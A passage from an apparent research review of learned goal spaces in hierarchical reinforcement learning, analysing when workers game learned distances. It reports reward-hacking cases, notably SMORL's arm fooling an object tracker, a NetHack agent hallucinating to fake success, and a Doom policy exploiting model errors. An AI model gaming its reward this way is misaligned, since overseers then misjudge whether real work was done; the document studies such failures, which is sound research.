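Li, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Subgoal Representations with Slow Dynamics*, proposed a simpler objective called LESSON. A manager that decides only every c steps has little use for features that change at every step, so LESSON looks for features that change slowly. Its training loss is

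|f(sₜ) − f(sₜ₊₁)|² + max(0, m − |f(sₜ) − f(sₜ₊ᶜ)|²)

The first term pulls the codes of consecutive states together. A constant code would make that term zero, so the second term pushes the codes of states c steps apart away from each other until their squared distance reaches a margin m.

With c = 10 and m = 1, if walking moves the code by 0.1 per step in a straight line, the loss is 0.01 + 0, because the code has moved by 1 after ten steps. A collapsed encoder has a loss of 0 + 1. An encoder that follows a leg swinging 0.5 forward and then 0.5 back has an even higher loss, 0.25 + 1, because the leg moves 0.5 at each step but is back where it started after ten. For a walking robot, the loss is therefore lower when the encoder tracks location than when it tracks posture.

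For LESSON, Li and colleagues also prove that the slowest features make the best goals for exploration, under assumptions that include independent features and a perfect worker. Suppose the manager picks goals at random between −10 and 10 in some feature, and the worker can change that feature by at most 1 before the next goal. Most goals are out of reach, so the worker usually goes as far as it can in one direction, and the variance of its movement rises from 0.33 without goals to 0.93 with them. If the worker could change the feature by up to 30, the same goals would limit its movement, and the variance would fall from 300 to 33.

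The LESSON paper argues that an agent using the near-optimal subgoal space explores poorly when the task reward is deceptive, meaning that it leads the agent towards a dead end. In Ant Push, for example, the reward rises as the robot walks straight at the target, until the block traps it. In tests using the published code for the near-optimal method, LESSON learned faster. LESSON reached 100 per cent success in Ant Maze after 1.5 million steps, less than half the time the near-optimal method needed. In a separate test with no reward, on a chain of 64 positions written in binary, slow features also led to wider exploration than the near-optimal representation.

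The average change in the code per step was 0.14 to 0.18 for LESSON on the ant tasks and 0.37 to 0.50 for the near-optimal encoder. These numbers depend on the scale of each space, since halving every code would halve the change per step. The near-optimal method came close to the oracle's performance in the original Ant Push trials, so its weakness may be slow exploration more than an inability to solve such tasks.

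LESSON's loss does not prevent the encoder from leaving out the cup. Suppose the code is (ax, by), where x is the arm's height and y is the cup's, and the arm moves one unit per step, sometimes carrying the cup and sometimes not. With a = 0.1, ten steps of the arm already satisfy the margin. Any nonzero b then raises the first term whenever the cup moves, without lowering any other term, so the loss is smallest at b = 0. A real arm moves less steadily, and a neural network can do more than scale its inputs. But representing an object that moves only with something already represented does little to reduce the loss.

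### When the encoder drifts

An encoder that trains alongside the worker can make stored rewards wrong. For example, the encoder might first give position x the code x. The manager sets the goal 4, the robot walks to position 4, and the system stores a reward of 0. If later training doubles the scale, position x has the code 2x. The goal 4 then corresponds to position 2, so the stored reward is wrong.

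| Position, with goal 4 | Stored reward | Correct reward now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −4 |

A worker that learns from the stored rewards will keep walking to position 4, although the current encoder places the goal at 2. This error can arise in LESSON's published procedure, which calculates each reward when the experience happens and stores it. The near-optimal algorithm instead recalculates rewards with the current encoder whenever it trains on old experience.

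Recalculation corrects the worker's records but not the manager's. The manager's record still links goal 4 to the task reward available at position 4, although a worker that follows that goal would now go to position 2. HIRO's relabelling addresses this kind of mismatch, and Li and colleagues suggest combining LESSON with a similar correction.

Drift can send a worker to the wrong state even when the worker isn't gaming its reward. The worker at position 4 isn't gaming that goal, because it earns a low reward of −4 under the current encoder. But an experimenter who logged only stored rewards couldn't distinguish drift from gaming.

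Freezing the encoder early would stop its representation from drifting but would also preserve the encoder's early errors. When Li and colleagues froze LESSON's encoder after 0.2 to 1 million steps on the image-based Ant Push task, performance fell.

HESS, the method from the 2021 work on stable codes, is a compromise between fixed and freely changing goal codes. Before each update, it ranks stored states by how well they already satisfy LESSON's objective. It then penalises changes to the codes of the best-fitting 30 per cent and lets the rest move freely. In the image version of Ant Maze without this penalty, the best first subgoal from the starting point was upwards in the code space after 250,000 steps but to the right after 650,000, so the manager would have had to relearn its first move.

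Li and colleagues found that the penalty, together with extra training on poorly fitting states, helped more with images than with measured variables. HESS beat LESSON on tasks with rare rewards, but it also has a strategy for seeking out new subgoals, so its lead doesn't show how much stability alone helped.

*S3* points out that the drift affects both levels, since the pattern of goals the manager gives the worker also keeps changing as the manager learns. It argues that methods that rewrite old experience address the effects of the drift without changing the relationship between the levels.

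### Probabilistic subgoals

In *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the codes steadier by smoothing them. Their method, HLPS, treats the encoder network's output as a noisy measurement of the true code. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs, then adjusts each code using the outputs for similar states.

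For example, if the network outputs 2 and 4 for two almost identical states, and the model's prior variance and noise variance are both 1, the model gives both states the code 2, which is the average output, 3, reduced by a third. If the states are unrelated, it only halves each output, to 1 and 2. This smoothing keeps the codes of neighbouring states from drifting apart by chance, but it could also give the same code to two scenes that differ only in the position of a small cup. A separate part of the loss pushes apart the codes of states that are many steps from each other, which may or may not be enough to keep the cup's position in the code.

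Wang and colleagues compared HLPS with other learned spaces and with three kinds of fixed goals. HRAC, one of the fixed-goal methods, resembles HIRO but also trains a network to keep subgoals within reach. The table gives the success rates after 5 million steps, averaged over ten seeds.

| Method | Goal space | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLPS | Learned | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
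| HESS | Learned | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| LESSON | Learned | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| HRAC | Fixed | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| HIRO | Fixed | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| True x and y position | Fixed | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.28 |

HIRO's success rate in Ant Push was 0.92 in the 2018 trials and 0.00 in the later ones. The later trials required the robot to finish within 1.5 units of the target instead of 5, used a maze half as large, trained for half as long, and scored the final policy instead of the best one found. Any of these changes could have hurt HIRO, so the two sets of results can't be combined into one ranking. Within the later trials, all the methods faced the same task settings, and the learned goal spaces did clearly better in Ant Push and Ant Fall.

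In the last row, the goal is the robot's true position, so the worker can earn the full reward only by being in the right place. This hierarchy still failed in 36 per cent of its Ant Maze attempts. Failures this frequent can evidently occur without an encoder that leaves out position, so a similar failure rate in a learned space would be no reason to suspect gaming.

Wang and colleagues also tested the methods with small random shifts in the robot's position and with images. With frequent rewards, replacing the robot's coordinates with images lowered HRAC's success in Ant Maze from 0.76 to 0.00, while HLPS's success fell only from 0.90 to 0.83. HRAC also failed almost completely on the other image tasks, except for one version of Ant Fall, where it scored 0.28 with images and 0.11 without. Most of these results agree with the 2018 finding that fixed goals fail when the variables they need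 are missing.

### Goal spaces built from graphs

Even when fixed positions are available as subgoals, a worker can game them without any encoder being involved. Suppose the manager sets a subgoal one unit north of the robot, on the other side of a thin wall, and the way round is 40 units long. A worker rewarded for straight-line closeness earns almost the full reward by standing against the wall, and earns less for most of the journey if it takes the long way round. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations*, argue more generally that straight-line distance often misrepresents the worker's progress.

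G4RL builds a graph while the agent explores. Each sufficiently new state becomes a node, and a link between two nodes records how often the agent has moved directly from one to the other. An encoder then learns a code for each node, so that the dot product of two codes predicts the strength of the link between their nodes. The worker earns its usual distance reward plus a bonus for being in a state strongly linked to the subgoal, and the manager earns a similar bonus for choosing subgoals strongly linked to the current state.

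A wall leaves no direct link between its two sides, so a worker standing against it should get little of the bonus. The training target is 0 for any two nodes without a direct link, however long the path between them, so the network can estimate longer distances only by generalising. The links have no direction, which suits a maze better than a task with irreversible moves, such as pushing a block into a chasm.

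Zhang and colleagues added G4RL to HIRO, HRAC, HESS and HLPS. It improved all four in the tasks they tried, according to learning curves averaged over 20 runs, although training took about twice as long. When they tested each bonus alone, the manager's helped more than the worker's, especially when rewards were rare. This comparison can't show whether misleading distances were the main cause of failure in these systems. If they were, one might expect correcting the worker's reward to help most, but the worker's bonus was only added to the old distance reward, which still rewarded a worker for standing against a wall.

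### Why ant tasks favour position

Nearly all of these benchmarks reward a robot for being in a certain place. An encoder that keeps only the robot's x and y coordinates is close to ideal for Ant Maze, and several of the papers evaluate their learned representations by how closely they resemble a map. These benchmarks suit fixed position goals and slow features equally well, and they rarely penalise an encoder for omitting an object.

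LESSON's hierarchy succeeded on Ant Push, where the robot has to move a block, even though its two-number code for that task closely resembled the robot's own position. The robot moves the block by walking into it, so a manager that sends the robot to the right places in the right order never needs to set a goal for the block. The arm's position would not be enough as a goal for picking up a cup, because the arm can reach the target height without the cup.

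Of the tasks in these trials, 7-DOF Pusher, in which a robot arm has to push a cylinder to a target, is the closest to the arm and the cup. After 5 million steps with rare rewards, Wang and colleagues report success rates of 0.54 for HLPS, 0.21 for HESS and 0.01 for LESSON. LESSON would be expected to score this low if its encoder left out the cylinder, but most of its trouble may have been with controlling the arm. It also scored only 0.06 on a companion task where the arm just had to move its gripper to a target, with no object to push.

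## What workers rewarded in a learned space have been seen to do

Researchers learn more from watching an agent than from its benchmark score, because they can compare its reward in the learned space with where the robot and the objects ended up. Most published observations of this kind come from agents that learn to reach goal images. An encoder turns a supplied picture of the wanted scene into a code, and the agent earns reward for bringing the code of its own camera image close to the goal's code.

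Most of these agents have only one level, and a sampler draws their practice goals from stored images or from a generative model of images. The agent has the same incentive as a worker in a hierarchy, but the sampler does not adjust its goals according to task success. A manager trained on the task return could stop setting goals that the worker games, or could send exaggerated ones, like the code that put the cup at a height of 30. These agents are therefore good evidence of what a learned reward encourages, but weaker evidence of how much return a full hierarchy would lose.

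### Moving the arm instead of the object

The clearest case of gaming comes from SMORL, an agent that Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2020) trained in *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* to push pucks around a table with a simulated robot arm, using only camera images. SMORL relies on SCALOR, a network that learns from video to split each image into objects and gives each object one code for its appearance and another for its position. At the start of an attempt, the program picks an object and draws a target position for it at random. The reward is minus the distance between the object's position code and the target. If the object is a puck, the arm's position should not affect the reward.

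To calculate the reward, the program has to find the same object in every new image. The first version relied on SCALOR's tracking, which gives each object an identity and carries it from one image to the next, partly by position. SCALOR assumes that two objects can't be in the same place. That is true on the table but not in a flat image, where an arm above a puck can cover it.

The agent learned to hold the arm exactly above the puck until the tracker assigned the puck's identity to the arm. It then moved the arm to the target, and the program recorded that the puck had arrived. Zadaianchuk and colleagues say that the agent obtained the maximum reward this way without moving the puck to the target.

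This meets the definition of subgoal gaming, since the reward was high and the puck was in the wrong place. The evidence is a description of what was seen, with no count of how often it happened. A test on single images would miss this kind of aliasing because the tracker has a memory. Its code for a scene depends on what came before, and the error appears only after the arm has passed over the puck.

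To compute the replacement reward, the program compares the goal object's appearance code with that of every object in the image and uses the position of the closest match. If no object matches closely enough, the agent receives a fixed penalty. In 3,000 detections from a robot acting at random, the appearance codes of the arm and three pucks formed well-separated groups, which suggests that the program would rarely confuse them. A trained agent might still find unusual views that a random one never produces. The penalty could also encourage the agent to hide a puck under the arm. It ranged from 0.75 to 1.5 depending on the task, so if a puck were further than that from its target, hiding it would earn more than leaving it in view. Zadaianchuk and colleagues do not report any agent doing this.

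With the new reward, SMORL brought pucks closer to their targets from random starting positions than two earlier image-based agents did. It still did much worse than an agent with access to the true coordinates. No direct comparison of the old and new rewards exists, so it is unknown how much closing the loophole improved real success.

The same experiments show why an untouched object is by itself poor evidence of gaming. A standard single-level agent that received the exact coordinates of every object could rearrange two pucks, but with three or four it failed to rearrange any. This agent had no encoder to exploit, and failed because moving several objects at once was too hard for it.

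SMORL avoids that difficulty by handling one object at a time. During testing, a fixed script gives the agent a set number of steps for one object in the goal image before moving to the next, and it skips any object whose position code is already close enough to its target. The script is a simple manager that can't learn, and it measures success in the learned space. If the agent gamed one goal, the script would count that object as solved and skip it. The published scores avoid this problem because they use the real distances between the pucks and their targets.

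### Matching the cart but not the pole

Warde-Farley and colleagues tested what DISCERN, the agent that learns to tell its goal from decoys, had learned to control. For each simulator variable, they compared the value the agent reached with the value in the goal state. They used 100 goal images per task and ran 20 attempts at each goal. A variable counted as matched if its final value differed from the goal value by no more than 10 per cent of the variable's possible range.

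In a task with a pole hinged to a cart on a track, DISCERN learned to match the cart's position but not the pole's angle. In another, where a robotic finger could spin a freely turning object, it matched the finger's pose but ignored the object. With a simple reaching arm, it matched both variables it controlled.

As with a cup that the worker never lifts, recording the pole would have helped the encoder little in training. The encoder was trained to pick out the true goal from a set of five images. Suppose it can distinguish ten equally common cart positions and the worker always moves the cart to its position in the goal. An encoder that records only the cart will then choose the right image 82 per cent of the time, if it guesses whenever a decoy shows the same cart position as the true goal. Recording the pole could improve this only if the worker had some control over the pole.

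DISCERN's designers wanted the agent to ignore part of the picture. In the submarine game Seaquest, it matched the submarine's position and ignored the fish, which the player can't directly control. The pole is harder to explain this way, because a skilled player can control it. Most of the goal images showed the pole at angles that gravity makes unstable, so the agent may have failed because balancing is difficult. The comparison covers the real variables but not the learned reward for the same attempts, so it doesn't show whether the agent was gaming that reward.

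Another observation looks more like aliasing. In a three-dimensional environment seen in first person, DISCERN learned to match the rough positions of the walls and horizon in the goal image, but not to reach the same place or viewpoint. Many places offer similar views, so an encoder that records only the layout of the image could give them similar codes. Warde-Farley and colleagues illustrate the behavior with averaged pictures of the final views but give no success rate.

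The DISCERN paper describes training as a cooperative game in which the worker communicates its goal to the encoder through the state it reaches. In principle, the two could settle on a signal that has little to do with reaching the goal. Training discourages this by replacing the goal, a quarter of the time, with one of the last few images from the same attempt and awarding the full reward, which pulls the codes of neighbouring images together. Without these replacements, the agent reached only 11.4 per cent of its goals in the Atari game Seaquest and 8 per cent in Montezuma's Revenge, about the same as random play. Either a private signal or a worker that had learned nothing could produce this result.

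### Cosine reward with and without objects

An experiment that changed the reward on several kinds of task gives stronger evidence that a learned distance can favour the robot's pose. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent called LEXA, which learns a world model from images and trains two policies on sequences the model generates. The explorer is trained to find situations the model cannot yet predict, and the achiever is trained to reach images drawn from the agent's past experience.

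In one version, the achiever's reward is the cosine between the code of its current state and the code of the goal. Mendonca and colleagues argue that this reward favors matching the entire image. They say the robot's own position is the easiest part to match, because the robot controls it directly, and that this leads to poor policies that ignore objects. They offer this explanation without counting the objects left in place or reporting the cosine in those cases.

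In the other version, the reward is minus the temporal distance, the estimated number of time steps the agent needs to reach the goal. The table shows the percentage of goals achieved under each reward, averaged over three training runs. Success depended on real positions or joint angles at the end of the attempt.

| Task | What the robot had to match | Cosine | Temporal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
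| Kitchen | Objects such as a kettle, a cabinet and a light switch | 6.0 | 37.5 |
| Bins | The arm's position, or one or two blocks | 45.8 | 69.4 |
| Four-legged robot | Its own pose | 56.1 | 31.4 |
| Two-legged walker | Its own pose | 73.1 | 36.7 |

The cosine reward did much better when the goal only required matching the robot's body, and much worse when the robot had to move objects. In the bins, it worked on simple goals, and most of its disadvantage came from the tasks with two blocks. One would expect this pattern from a reward that depends mostly on the robot's pose, whereas a reward that was simply worse should have lost in every setting.

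The success rates still don't establish gaming, because the failing achievers may have earned low cosine rewards. The choice of reward also affects the training data. Half of LEXA's real experience comes from the achiever, so an achiever that leaves objects alone gives the world model fewer examples of objects moving. Part of the gap in the kitchen could therefore come from a poorer world model.

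Mendonca and colleagues also describe seeing a robot that could reach simple goals but matched only its arm's position on pushing tasks. It was trained with DIAYN, a comparison method that rewards an agent for behaving in ways that let a network identify which skill it is using. They again give no count of how often this happened. DIAYN's reward is not a distance to the goal, so the behaviour does not show what a distance reward would encourage.

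### How temporal distance changes the reward

LEXA learns its temporal distance from pairs of states in the same generated sequence. A network receives codes of the two images and predicts the number of steps between them, divided by the sequence length H. LEXA also trains the network on some pairs from different sequences, labeled with the maximum distance of 1. The agent learned more slowly without these pairs.

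In the example of the arm and the cup, raising the empty arm increases the temporal distance from six steps to eleven. If H is 15 and the estimates are accurate, the shortcut lowers the reward from −0.40 to −0.73. The cup's small weight in the code need not matter, because the network can learn that a slight difference in the code corresponds to many steps of work. Mendonca and colleagues report that temporal distance helped LEXA account for small objects such as the light switch.

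Temporal distance corrects for a code that gives the cup too little weight, but the network cannot recover information that the code has lost entirely. If the encoder gives the cup a weight of 0, the raised empty arm has the same code as the target, and the network must estimate the same distance for both. LEXA's codes come from a world model that learns partly by reconstructing images, so they could still omit a small object.

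It also gives little guidance over long distances. If H were 5, both the start and the shortcut would be beyond the limit and earn about −1, so the reward would no longer discourage raising the empty arm. The estimates also depend on the achiever's current skill. If the achiever usually takes twelve steps to make a move that needs six, the network will learn an estimate of twelve. Mendonca and colleagues expect this error to shrink as the policy improves.

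Good exploration mattered as well. An earlier method, DDL, also rewarded the agent with a learned temporal distance but had no separate explorer. In the same tests, it achieved none of the kitchen goals and 35.4 per cent of the bin goals, fewer than LEXA achieved with the cosine reward. Using a temporal distance therefore did not make up for rarely seeing objects move. Later agents, including those in *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) and *Learning World Models for Unconstrained Goal Navigation* (2024), have kept LEXA's combination of a world model and a temporal reward.

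### Workers that did move the object

A worker rewarded for reducing distance in a learned space does not always neglect objects. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, got good results with the simplest version of this reward. Their agent, RIG, compresses images with a variational autoencoder, and its reward is minus the straight-line distance between the current code and the goal code. During practice, it uses random codes drawn from the autoencoder as goals.

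In simulated pushing tasks, RIG performed nearly as well as an agent that used the true positions for both its observations and its reward. On a real robot arm, it left the puck an average of 4.5 cm from the target over 15 attempts, compared with 14.9 cm for an agent whose reward depended on raw pixels. Nair and colleagues measured these distances by hand. This mattered because they had no record of the puck's position during training, and their learning curve for the task shows only the learned reward, which could also have risen if the arm had learned to match its own position to the goal and left the puck alone.

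RIG had more trouble with several objects. When Zadaianchuk and colleagues tested it on rearranging two pucks from random starting positions, it showed no sign of progress after a million steps. They do not report its learned reward, so the failure could have several causes. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) points out that RIG's random codes may describe scenes the robot cannot reach. A worker practising on such goals would learn little, but it would also receive little reward, so it would not be gaming.

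In *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals*, Kanu, Dessalene and colleagues (2020) placed a manager above a worker of this kind to control a simulated arm, which was given instructions such as moving the green puck north of the blue one. They trained the worker first, with a reward based on distance in the learned space. The manager then learned to choose goal codes for the worker, with a reward based on the real distances between the objects and their targets. The manager could adapt to the worker, for example by avoiding codes that led it to move only the arm.

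The hierarchy followed 18.3 per cent of instructions with one puck and a landmark, and 32.2 per cent with two pucks. A similar hierarchy that used true coordinates as goals followed 8.1 and 19.5 per cent. These results, from three training runs, do not suggest that the learned space was the main problem. Kanu and colleagues say the worker's performance appeared to limit both systems.

The coordinates used for comparison were an imperfect standard because they included the gripper as well as the pucks. Suppose a goal requires the gripper to move 20 cm and one puck to move 5 cm. Moving only the gripper removes 76 per cent of the straight-line distance to the goal, so even a worker with true coordinates has an incentive to match the gripper's position first. The learned code also had an unusual advantage, because Kanu and colleagues knew that six coordinates varied in the scene and gave it six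 numbers. The right size would be harder to choose for a cluttered kitchen.

### How common the behaviour is

Published accounts cannot be used to estimate how often robots game learned distances, because they are a selection of striking cases. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour in 2026, 16 of them newly documented, and they note that researchers usually share such stories informally. SMORL's exploit appears in an appendix that explains why its designers changed the reward, and the remark about Director's workers staying near the origin likewise justifies a formula. A team that started with a safer reward would have had nothing to report, so the small number of detailed accounts is not evidence that the behaviour is rare.

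Among recent robot experiments, the shoe-packing work by Protopapa and colleagues in 2026 comes closest to showing subgoal gaming. Gaming could explain why the failing policies did not complete the task, but we can't tell whether it does without knowing how much distance reward they earned.

There is broader evidence that agents exploit learned rewards. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) calls this the main challenge when a network learns a reward function from examples with known rewards. It proposes a second network that checks whether the reward estimate for a state is reliable and cancels the reward if it is not. SMORL's penalty for an unrecognised object has a similar purpose.

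A policy trained inside a learned world model can also exploit the model's errors. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that practised inside a learned model of the shooting game Doom. It found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing, and could make fireballs disappear as they formed. A policy that relies on such errors will fail in the real game. LEXA's achiever also trains inside a learned model, so it could in principle earn reward for lifting a cup that the model wrongly predicts will rise. Mendonca and colleagues have the achiever practise in the real environment as well, partly to correct such errors.

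An agent may also change what the reward function detects without changing the thing it stands for. In another account, an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack was meant to find a character called the Oracle. Instead, it stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters look like other characters. The program recorded a success whenever a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, so the agent appeared to succeed in 40 per cent of attempts. This check was part of the game environment and used no learned distance, but it failed in much the same way as SMORL's tracker. Earlier agents had not found the trick, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more effectively. A more capable worker may therefore game a goal space that another worker has not.

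## What probing shows about the goal spaces of hierarchical world models

To probe an encoder, researchers freeze it and train a second, small network to recover known facts, such as an object's position, from its outputs. This tests whether the encoder of a robot that left a puck behind had recorded the puck, which watching the robot can't show. Some of the most detailed probes of a hierarchy's goal spaces were done on world models built in 2026, in which the lower level is a planner and not a trained policy. The upper level predicts a subgoal as a point in a learned space, and the lower level searches for actions whose predicted outcome lies close to that point.

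Much of what applies to a worker also applies to a planner, because the planner's score depends on the world only through the encoder. But a planner doesn't improve with practice, so it has to find a shortcut again on each attempt. The upper level in these systems also isn't trained on a task reward, so it can't learn to avoid subgoals that the lower level games, or to send exaggerated ones.

Planning adds another source of error, because the planner scores the outcome its model predicts, and the real outcome may differ. To distinguish model error from subgoal gaming, an experimenter has to encode the state the robot actually reached and measure its distance from the subgoal. If the predicted distance is small but the measured distance is large, the model was wrong. If both are small and the world is still in the wrong state, the planner has gamed its subgoal.

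### How H-JEPA sets and pursues subgoals

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns by predicting its own future codes, without using rewards or reconstructing images. According to *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026), Yann LeCun proposed a hierarchical version as a concept but did not specify how to train it. Zhang, Terver and colleagues built a working version in October 2026 (*H-JEPA*).

Level 1 of H-JEPA encodes a camera image as 192 or 384 numbers and predicts this code five time steps ahead. Each higher level encodes the code from the level below with its own encoder and usually predicts twice as far ahead. Higher levels also compress the intervening actions into a macro-action of four numbers.

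1. The program encodes the current image and a goal image at both levels.
2. Level 2 searches for macro-actions whose last predicted code is as close as possible to the goal's level-2 code.
3. The first predicted code along that path becomes the subgoal g.
4. Level 1 searches for motor commands. It predicts the level-1 code z that they lead to, passes z through the level-2 encoder E and minimises |E(z) − g|².
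5. The robot acts for ten time steps, and planning starts again.

Each search begins with a set of random action sequences and adjusts them by gradient descent to reduce the distance.

Zhang and colleagues use a regulariser called SIGReg to stop the encoder from giving every input the same code. SIGReg projects a batch of codes onto 1,024 random directions and penalises departures from a standard bell curve along them, so a constant code incurs a large penalty. This equalises the spread across directions of the code, but those directions need not correspond to separate things in the world. An encoder with a 192-dimensional code could in principle use nearly all the dimensions for a robot's arm and very few for a cup.

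### What the probes found

Zhang and colleagues trained a two-layer network on the frozen codes of each level. They measured its error on a scale where 0 is perfect recovery and 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

In an ant maze seen through a camera, the probe recovered the robot's position accurately from all four levels, but the robot's body state (its posture and speeds) became harder to recover at each higher level. When a separate decoder turned the codes back into pictures, the legs blurred while the robot's place in the maze stayed clear. The result was similar in a simpler four-room environment, where a second dot wanders and occasionally teleports. The wandering dot's position faded at higher levels, while the position of the dot the agent controls did not.

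This happens because each encoder trains together with a network that has to predict its codes. Features the network can't predict raise the training error, so the encoder tends to drop them. In one typical ant recording, the robot's position varied over a period of about 35 frames and its body state over about four. The network can still predict roughly where the robot will be many strides ahead, but can barely predict where each leg will be.

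The fading depended on that difference in speed. In the two environments above and a humanoid one, the fastest feature varied 3.1 to 12.7 times as fast as the slowest, and the second level lost information about the fast feature. In two simulated manipulation tasks and a set of real robot videos, the ratio was only 1.2 to 1.6, and the second level kept nearly all the information in the first.

A probe measures whether a code contains a fact, but not how much that fact counts in the distance. In the example of the arm and the cup, where the code is (x, 0.1y), a probe can recover the cup's height exactly by multiplying the second number by ten, even though the cup counts for little in the distance. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that a fact has much weight in the distance, though a failed one is good evidence that the goal space has lost the fact.

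One result suggests that this matters in practice. In the second manipulation task, Cube, an arm must pick up a cube and place it. Probes of two-level models recovered the state of the scene about equally well from both levels. But when the experimenters planned with level 1 alone and measured the distance to the goal in the level-2 space, success fell from 24.0 to 13.3 per cent. The drop could be explained by the level-2 distance giving too little weight to the cube, but the comparison doesn't report that distance at the end of the failed attempts.

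### Cost maps and scores in the ant maze

To see what a planner follows, Zhang and colleagues picked one place in the maze and mapped the distance to it from every other state in each level's space. In the level-1 space, the distance was nearly constant except close to the chosen place, so a planner that starts far away gets almost no guidance. At higher levels, the distance rose smoothly along the corridors. The maps come from a single training run of a three-level model.

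Hierarchical models also succeeded more often in ant maze tasks. A flat, one-level model succeeded in 18.0 per cent of them, while H-JEPA succeeded in 39.3 per cent with two levels, 73.3 per cent with three and 63.3 per cent with four, averaged over three training runs with 50 tasks each. The exact numbers can change with retraining. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WARP-JEPA*, retrained the three-level model with the official settings and got 58.7 per cent with the original planner, which is still far above the flat model.

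Adding levels changes both the goal space and the length of each search. To separate these two effects, Zhang and colleagues kept the level-1 model and its planner fixed and changed only the space in which they measured distance to the goal. For each ant maze model, the table shows the best result from any upper-level space next to the result for full hierarchical planning.

| Levels in the model | Level-1 planning, best upper-level cost | Full hierarchical planning |
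|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.3% | 39.3% |
| 3 | 22.0% | 73.3% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 63.3% |

In every model, at least one upper-level space outperformed the level-1 space. But with the better distance alone, the three-level model reached only 22.0 per cent. That was four points above the separately trained flat model, a difference within the margin of error. Most of the three-level model's advantage appeared only when the upper levels also set subgoals.

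Giving each level its own space still helped once there were subgoals, but not in every task. Zhang and colleagues compared H-JEPA with a version in which all levels share one space, using the same data and training settings. With three levels, H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as the shared-space version in the ant maze. Its lead was smaller on Cube and negligible in the four rooms and on Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position.

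The cost-only test gave mixed results in other environments. In the four-room environment, the level-2 distance raised a two-level model's success from 9.3 to 38.7 per cent, but the separately trained flat model reached 40.7 per cent without it. On Push-T, the choice of space made no clear difference. On Cube, the level-3 and level-4 distances roughly halved success. A more abstract distance seems to help when the goal is a place, but it showed no clear benefit in these tests when the goal was the arrangement of an object.

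### Details that the score leaves out

In the ant maze, discarding information about the legs made goals easier to pursue, because being in mid-stride then added less to the robot's distance from the goal. Discarding it also removes the legs from the lower level's score. Level 1 still models the legs and needs them to plan a walk, but step 4 of the procedure passes its prediction through the level-2 encoder before comparing it with the subgoal, so anything the encoder discards has no effect on the score.

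If the level-2 code kept only position, a plan that leaves the robot standing at the subgoal and one that leaves it there on its back would both have a cost of 0. This is an inference from the formula. Zhang and colleagues neither tested for nor reported a case in which a planner reached its subgoal with the discarded part of the state wrong.

Such a case would have been hard to find in their maze, because an attempt succeeds if the robot comes within 1.0 unit of the goal's x and y position, whatever its posture. The need to keep walking also makes up for some of the missing check, since a robot on its back can't reach the next subgoal. The risk should be greatest at the last subgoal, or with an object that no later subgoal depends on.

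Towards the end of an attempt, the upper levels drop out and level 1 plans straight to the goal. In the ant maze and the four rooms, the planner is set so that level 1 still measures the distance in an upper-level space. On Push-T and Cube, the active level uses its own code of the goal, so the final approach is scored with all the detail that level 1 has kept. This second setting protects against gaming, at least for details that survive in the level-1 code, though Zhang and colleagues don't present it as a protection.

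### Collapse onto slow features

The camera and background stay the same in simulation, so Zhang and colleagues also tested H-JEPA on DROID, a collection of videos of people operating real robot arms. The room, lighting and objects in DROID change from one episode to the next. On these videos, the encoder kept information about the scene but discarded information about the moving arm. The background is easy to predict because it will look the same a second later, while the arm is predictable only from its actions.

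This is a representation collapse within each episode. Codes from different rooms are far apart, but every moment in one room has nearly the same code. As with a constant encoder, the robot's code is therefore always close to its goal, and no action looks much better than another. LESSON is designed to favour slow features, but a code that identified only the room would not satisfy its loss.

The regulariser, SIGReg, was in place throughout and did not prevent the collapse. An appendix explains why with a construction that gives each room its own random point, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, and uses that point as the code for every frame filmed there. The rule "the next code equals the current one" is then always right, so the prediction error is 0. SIGReg is computed over frames from many rooms, and their codes form a perfect bell curve, so it adds no penalty beyond its normal minimum.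 Zhang and colleagues prove that no regulariser that depends only on the overall distribution of codes can exclude this solution.

The construction needs many different scenes, because if every episode has the same background, all the codes coincide and the regulariser penalises them. This fits the measurements, in which 75 per cent of the variance in the codes lay between episodes on DROID, against 28 per cent on Cube.

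The proof shows that the collapsed solution is among the best available, but it doesn't show that training must find it. An encoder that tracked a perfectly controllable arm could also have a prediction error of 0. But in all 15 runs on DROID without further protection, the model's predictions ended up barely depending on its actions. Increasing the weight on SIGReg only delayed this.

DROID has no simulator, so Zhang and colleagues scored plans by how closely the arm's planned path followed the human operator's. They call the measure Fréchet fidelity:

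fidelity = (d₀ − d) / d₀

Here d is the distance between the planned and human paths, and d₀ is the distance between the human path and staying still. If staying still misses the human path by 40 centimetres and the plan misses it by 30, fidelity is 25 per cent. Staying still scores 0, and a plan that misses by more than staying still scores below 0. The collapsed model scored about 0 in the main comparison. In the series of 15 runs, the setting that lasted longest averaged 8 per cent at its peak and finished at −81 per cent.

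Effective rank, a common check for collapse, would have missed the problem, because variation between rooms is enough to produce a high rank. Without SIGReg, the codes had an effective rank of 1 to 14 out of a possible 384, an obvious collapse. With SIGReg, the rank was high in every run, but models with no other protection still planned little better than an arm that stays still.

### Predicting the action from two states

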